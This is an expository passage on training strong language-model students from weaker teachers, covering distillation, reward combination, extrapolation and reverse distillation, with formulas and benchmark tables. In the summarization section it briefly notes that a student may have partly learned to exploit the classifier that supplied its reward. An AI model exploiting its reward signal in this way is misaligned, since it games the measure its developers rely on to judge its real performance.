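*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) explains why a weak teacher can hold back a strong student. If the teacher gives the correct next step a probability of 0.6 and the student already gives it 0.9, distillation pushes the student down to 0.6. A student that matched its teacher at every prefix would solve each problem as often as the teacher does, so it would have the same pass@k for every $k$.

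Training stops before the student fully matches its teacher, and the loss doesn't measure accuracy, so the remaining differences can happen to help. Agarwal and colleagues saw this when they distilled one FLAN-T5 Large model into another. The teacher, which they had fine-tuned on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, solved 20.5% of the test set. The student, which had no such training, solved 14.4%. After distillation, the student scored higher than its teacher, and it did best when it trained on text it had generated itself.

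A perfect copy of the teacher would have scored 20.5% on GSM8K, because the models always chose their most probable token in these tests, so the student's extra accuracy must come from places where it didn't match the teacher. One possible cause is that the teacher may have memorised some of its training solutions. It trained for 10,000 steps on about 5,300 fixed solutions, and would have seen each one about 60 times if the batch size was 32, as in distillation. The student learned from probabilities on fresh text, which is harder to memorise. The comparison doesn't match compute, since distillation lasted 40,000 steps and the teacher got no extra training. It also counts only one answer per problem, so it doesn't measure coverage.

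In recent mathematics experiments, plain on-policy distillation has brought students roughly level with their teachers.

| Experiment | Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | The same model after 500 steps of GRPO | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | The same model after 1,200 steps of GRPO | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 48.8 | 46.5 |
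| Park and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 38.7 | 39.4 |

The half-point lead in the first row is too small to distinguish from chance. Yang and colleagues used four contests of 30 problems each and sampled 32 answers to each problem. The difference between two such averages can have a standard error of up to 1.1 points from random variation in the answers alone.

### Adding an outcome reward

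The most direct way past the teacher is to reward the student for something other than agreement. Agarwal and colleagues proposed maximising a weighted combination:

$$(1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(y)\big] \;-\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[D(q\,\|\,p)(y|x)\big]$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for an answer and $\alpha$ is the weight of distillation. At $\alpha = 1$ the student only imitates, and at $\alpha = 0$ it only pursues the reward. In between, the optimum is no longer the teacher. If $D$ is reverse KL over whole answers, the best student is a reweighted teacher:

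$$p^*(y) \propto q(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, r(y)\Big)$$

If the teacher solves a problem 30% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the best student solves it 32% of the time at $\alpha = 0.9$, 54% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and almost always at $\alpha = 0.1$. GKD's token-by-token loss follows this formula only roughly.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the combination on news summarization, because even large models write summaries that the article doesn't support. They trained a 250-million-parameter T5 student with JSD(0.9), using a reward from a classifier that judges whether the article implies the summary. As $\alpha$ rose, ROUGE-2 went up and the improvement in factual consistency shrank. The student's summaries were more consistent than those of its teacher, a model 12 times as large. They also had a higher ROUGE-2 than summaries from a student trained on the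 same kind of reward but kept close to its own starting point instead of to the teacher.

The student surpassed its teacher on the quality that the reward measured, but this result is weaker than it sounds. The reward was also the measure of consistency, so the student may have partly learned to exploit the classifier. Agarwal and colleagues say that adding distillation to reinforcement learning adds little overhead, since the teacher replaces a frozen copy of the student that the software would otherwise run. They don't compare the methods at equal compute or report an equivalent of pass@k.

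#### When the reward and the teacher disagree

In the earlier GRPO example, 4 of 16 answers were correct and each correct one got an advantage of +1.73. Suppose one of the correct answers contains an unusual step to which the student gives a probability of 0.6 and the teacher only 0.06, so its sampled-token score is −2.30. If the two signals are added with equal weights, the total is 0.5 × 1.73 − 0.5 × 2.30, or −0.29, and training makes the step less likely even though the answer was right. The reward outweighs the teacher's signal only if the teacher's weight $\alpha$ is below 0.43.

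That threshold falls as the student improves. When 12 of the 16 answers are correct, the advantage of a correct answer is only +0.58, and $\alpha$ must be below 0.20 for the step to become more likely. When all 16 are correct, the advantage is zero and only the teacher's score determines the update. With fixed weights, the teacher therefore has more influence over disputed tokens late in training, when that influence is least useful to a student that could surpass it.

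One remedy is to phase the teacher out. Park and colleagues did this in one of their baselines, KDRL, which combines verifier rewards with on-policy distillation. They reduced the weight of distillation to zero during training. Averaged over five checkpoints, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 44.0 on mathematics with KDRL and 39.4 with either GRPO or distillation alone. The combination doesn't always help, though. On programming, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 36.3 with KDRL and 38.5 with distillation alone. These runs used the same number of updates and sampled answers, and the scores are average accuracies, not coverage.

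MiMo-V2-Flash's default training also combines the two signals, but as noted earlier, the published scores don't separate the reward's contribution from the teachers'.

### Amplifying what the teacher learned

If reinforcement learning improved the teacher by shifting its probabilities, a student can be better still by going further in the same direction. This is the idea behind Yang and colleagues' reward extrapolation. It builds on the identity between distillation and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which the reward and the penalty have equal weight. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a scaling factor, written $\kappa$ here:

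$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\kappa \log \frac{q(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] - \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad p^*(y) \propto q(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\kappa - 1}$$

The formula on the right gives the best possible student. At $\kappa = 1$, this student is identical to the teacher. Below 1 it lies between the reference model and the teacher, and above 1 it lies beyond the teacher. For example, if there are two possible tokens and reinforcement learning raised the first one's probability from 20% to 60%, its target probability changes with $\kappa$ as follows.

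| $\kappa$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 20% | 38% | 60% | 70% | 79% |

In the training loop, each token's advantage becomes

$$\log\frac{q(y_t)}{p(y_t)} + (\kappa - 1)\log\frac{q(y_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

Once the student matches the teacher, the first part is zero, but the second still pushes the student in the direction that training moved the teacher.

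There is good reason to expect this to work, because it resembles repeating the teacher's training with a weaker KL penalty. If the teacher is the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, then $q/p_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, and raising it to the power $\kappa$ gives $\exp(\kappa r/\beta)$. Extrapolating with $\kappa = 1.25$ therefore has the same optimum as training with $\beta$ reduced by a fifth. Yang and colleagues trained their teachers without a KL penalty, so for those teachers this argument is only an analogy.

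#### Gains and the point of failure

Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode as the student. The original student also served as the reference model, and the teachers were separate copies of it trained with GRPO. The figures are averages over four mathematics and three programming benchmarks.

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
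| Teacher (500 steps of GRPO on mathematics, 300 on programming) | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Extrapolation, $\kappa = 1.25$ | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| Teacher after 1,200 steps of GRPO | 51.9 | 63.1 |
| Ordinary distillation from that teacher | 51.7 | 62.9 |
| Extrapolation from that teacher, $\kappa = 1.25$ | 52.2 | 64.3 |

Extrapolation and ordinary distillation used the same number of steps and sampled answers, so their compute was nearly equal. Extrapolation added only a forward pass through the reference model. Yang and colleagues also checked whether the teacher had stopped training too early. Another 100 steps of GRPO brought the mathematics teacher to 46.9, still below the extrapolated student's 48.0. Those 100 steps used about 102,000 sampled answers, compared with about 51,000 for the student's 50 distillation steps.

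This result is less impressive when compared with teachers trained for longer. The 1,200-step mathematics teacher scored almost four points higher than the student that extrapolated from the 500-step teacher. At the average rate of improvement between those two teachers, extrapolation's two-point gain equals the gain from about 240 more steps of GRPO. The student that extrapolated from the stronger teacher beat it by only 0.3 points. On mathematics, extrapolation seems mostly to produce sooner the gains that more reinforcement learning would also have produced, though that can still save a lot of compute. The pattern may not be general, because on programming the student beat the stronger teacher by 1.2 points.

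At $\kappa = 1.5$, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues attribute this to tokens with very large log-ratios, which may reflect bias in the teacher instead of skill. Suppose reinforcement learning accidentally raised the teacher's probability of a useless token from 0.01% to 1%. The student's target probability for that token is about 3% at $\kappa = 1.25$ and about 9% at $\kappa = 1.5$, so a quirk that was harmless at 1% becomes a frequent mistake. The students' answers also grew longer as $\kappa$ rose, so part of the gain may come from writing more at test time.

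Extrapolation can also improve a merged model. With one mathematics teacher and one programming teacher, the student averaged 47.7 on mathematics and 62.0 on programming, above both teachers. ExPO, which takes much less compute, skips distillation and instead averages the teachers' weights, then moves the result further from the original model's weights. It scored higher than the student on programming (62.6) but lower on mathematics (45.0).

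#### Choosing the reference model

The choice of reference matters whenever $\kappa$ differs from 1. If the teacher began as a copy of the student, their shared starting point is the natural reference, because the ratio $q/p_{\text{ref}}$ then reflects only what training changed.

With a larger teacher, a ratio against the original student also reflects differences in size and general knowledge. Using this ratio, Yang and colleagues still raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score from 42.6 without extrapolation to 45.3 with it. Both scores were well below the 30-billion-parameter teacher's 59.7, so extrapolation doesn't remove the limits of a small model.

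A better reference is the larger teacher as it was before reinforcement learning. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 4-billion-parameter teachers, extrapolation consistently worked better with this reference than with the student as the reference. It takes more compute, however, and developers often don't have that earlier version of the teacher.

All of these scores are average accuracies, which estimate pass@1. Ge and colleagues tested extrapolation and other methods with up to 1,024 attempts and found that higher pass@1 often came with lower coverage.

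### Using a small model's training to improve a larger one

Developers can also use the change that reinforcement learning made to one model to train a different one, so they could run reinforcement learning on a small model and transfer the result to a large one.

Direct-OPD does this by comparing a small model after reinforcement learning, $q^+$, with the same model before it, $q^-$. Each token that the large student writes gets the reward

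$$\log q^+(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log q^-(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A token scores zero when both versions assign it the same probability, whatever that probability is. The small model's general weaknesses are present in both versions, so they largely cancel.

Weak-to-strong distillation, from Yu and colleagues, turns the same ratio into a teacher. It applies the small model's change to the large student's own starting probabilities, $p_0$:

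$$\tilde q(k) \propto p_0(k) \left(\frac{q^+(k)}{q^-(k)}\right)^{\kappa}$$

The student then minimises reverse KL to this proxy teacher on its own rollouts. If the student starts as $q^-$, the per-token formula is the same as Yang and colleagues'. An example with two possible next steps shows how the method avoids being limited by the weak teacher's performance.

| | Good step | Bad step |
|---|---|---|
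| Small model before reinforcement learning | 20% | 80% |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 60% | 40% |
| Large student at the start | 90% | 10% |
| Proxy teacher, $\kappa = 1$ | 98% | 2% |

Ordinary distillation from the trained small model would lower the student's probability of taking the good step from 90% to 60%. The proxy teacher raises it to 98%, because reinforcement learning made that step more likely in the small model.

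With a Qwen3-8B student and Qwen3-4B experts, Yu and colleagues' method reached an average accuracy of 51.8 on mathematics, compared with 46.5 for ordinary distillation and 48.8 for the expert. On programming it reached 60.9, above ordinary distillation's 58.7 but below the expert's 61.5. Both methods ran for 100 steps, and each step took 20% longer with the proxy teacher. Yu and colleagues did not run GRPO on the 8B student for comparison.

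The two small models don't have to come from reinforcement learning. Using the ordinary Qwen3-4B as $q^+$ and Qwen3-0.6B as $q^-$ raised the student's mathematics average from 17.0 to 23.0, even though both models were weaker than the student. Using a 1.7-billion-parameter model as $q^-$ instead reduced the gain from 6.0 to 4.7 points, probably because the two models then differed less. Giving one small model a correct hint and a wrong hint produced a gain of only 1.4 points.

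These students trained in non-thinking mode, so their gains look more like new ability than they probably are. Yu and colleagues' best student scored 68.9 on AIME 2024, but the released Qwen3-8B scores 76.0 in thinking mode, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The student may largely have learned to reason at length without being in thinking mode. It surpassed its teacher, but this is weak evidence that a small model can teach a larger one something the larger model couldn't already do.

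### Reverse distillation: keeping the checker in charge

A proxy teacher is still a fixed target, so the student's optimum depends on what the small model learned. Park and colleagues propose on-policy reverse distillation, which makes the checker's reward the only objective and uses the small model to speed up training.

1. The student writes several answers to a problem, and a checker scores them, as in GRPO. At each token, this produces a push on the student's logits, $g$.
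2. The small model reads the same text in its versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The software subtracts their log-probabilities, centres the result on zero and scales it to length 1. This gives a direction $d$.
3. The software enlarges the part of $g$ that lies along $d$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\, d$$

In this formula $\lambda$ is the strength of the guidance, 0.5 by default, and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in GKD, which is the student data fraction. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and writes the first in an answer with an advantage of +1. The push $g$ is then (+0.5, −0.3, −0.2). If reinforcement learning made the small model favour the first token over the other two, $d$ is (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), and the enlarged push is about (+0.75, −0.43, −0.33).

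If reinforcement learning had instead made the first token less likely in the small model, every number in $d$ would change sign, and so would $d \cdot g$. These changes would cancel, so the enlarged push would be the same. The checker therefore determines which way the student moves, and the small model affects only which differences between tokens get larger updates. The exception is a warm-up period, when the software applies less of the enlargement if $d$ and $g$ disagree.

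Park and colleagues prove that, for the logits at each token, $\tilde g$ is zero only when $g$ is zero, so the small model doesn't add a target of its own. Training may still end with a different model than GRPO would produce, because the same weights determine the logits for millions of prefixes.

#### Results with weaker teachers

The table gives averages over five checkpoints, so a method that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same accuracy later. The teacher was the smaller model in every pair.

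| | Mathematics | Logic and number puzzles | Programming | Visual tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 54.8 |
| Teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 | 67.7 |
| GRPO | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 64.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| Reverse distillation | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 67.5 |

Park and colleagues gave every method the same prompts, sampled answers and number of updates. Each update took 11.9% longer with reverse distillation than with GRPO, but reverse distillation reached the teacher's level with 33–67% fewer updates, so it needed roughly 25–63% less time. These figures exclude the time spent training the teacher. The comparison is based on average accuracy, so the effect on coverage is unknown.

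On Knights & Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, a teacher that solved only 29% of the puzzles helped its student solve about 88%, well above GRPO. This is the clearest example here of a student far surpassing its teacher, though the student also had a checker to learn from.

Direct-OPD and weak-to-strong distillation don't use a checker during the student's training, which puts them at a disadvantage in Park and colleagues' comparison. Across AIME 2024 and two kinds of puzzle, Direct-OPD averaged 37.8, GRPO 45.4, weak-to-strong distillation 49.2 and reverse distillation 60.8. Park and colleagues also took the settings for Direct-OPD and weak-to-strong distillation from the original papers, although they note that both methods are sensitive to how strongly the small model's change is applied.

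A poorly chosen reference can still hold the student back. On a puzzle called Color Cube, reinforcement learning had made the small model's answers much shorter. Reverse distillation amplified the shortening along with the useful changes, and the student stalled at 52.5%, below GRPO. Most of the shortening had happened by step 30, and when Park and colleagues used the checkpoint from that step as the reference, the student reached 89.5%.

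#### A larger teacher and a smaller student

Reverse distillation also works with a stronger teacher. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 10.0% on AIME 2024, with a Qwen3-8B teacher that scored 52.3%. The student's average score over five checkpoints was 33.6% with reverse distillation, 29.8% with ordinary distillation, 25.3% with KDRL and 18.9% with GRPO. These averages include early checkpoints, so they understate the final score of a student that improved steadily.

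The students had equal numbers of updates and sampled answers, but the teacher had already trained for 105 steps of GRPO. At the same batch size and answer length, a teacher step takes almost five times as much compute as a student step, so the teacher's training would take as much as about 490 student updates. The comparison with GRPO is therefore fair only for a developer who already has the teacher.

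Reverse distillation fails when the student almost never succeeds. In another experiment with Knights & Knaves, most of a Qwen3-1.7B-Base student's answers were invalid, so most groups had identical rewards and $g$ was zero, which left nothing for the method to enlarge. Reverse distillation, KDRL and GRPO all stayed below 20%, while ordinary on-policy distillation reached 40.5%. Park and colleagues suggest starting such a student with brief fine-tuning or distillation, then switching to reverse distillation once it can produce answers the checker accepts.
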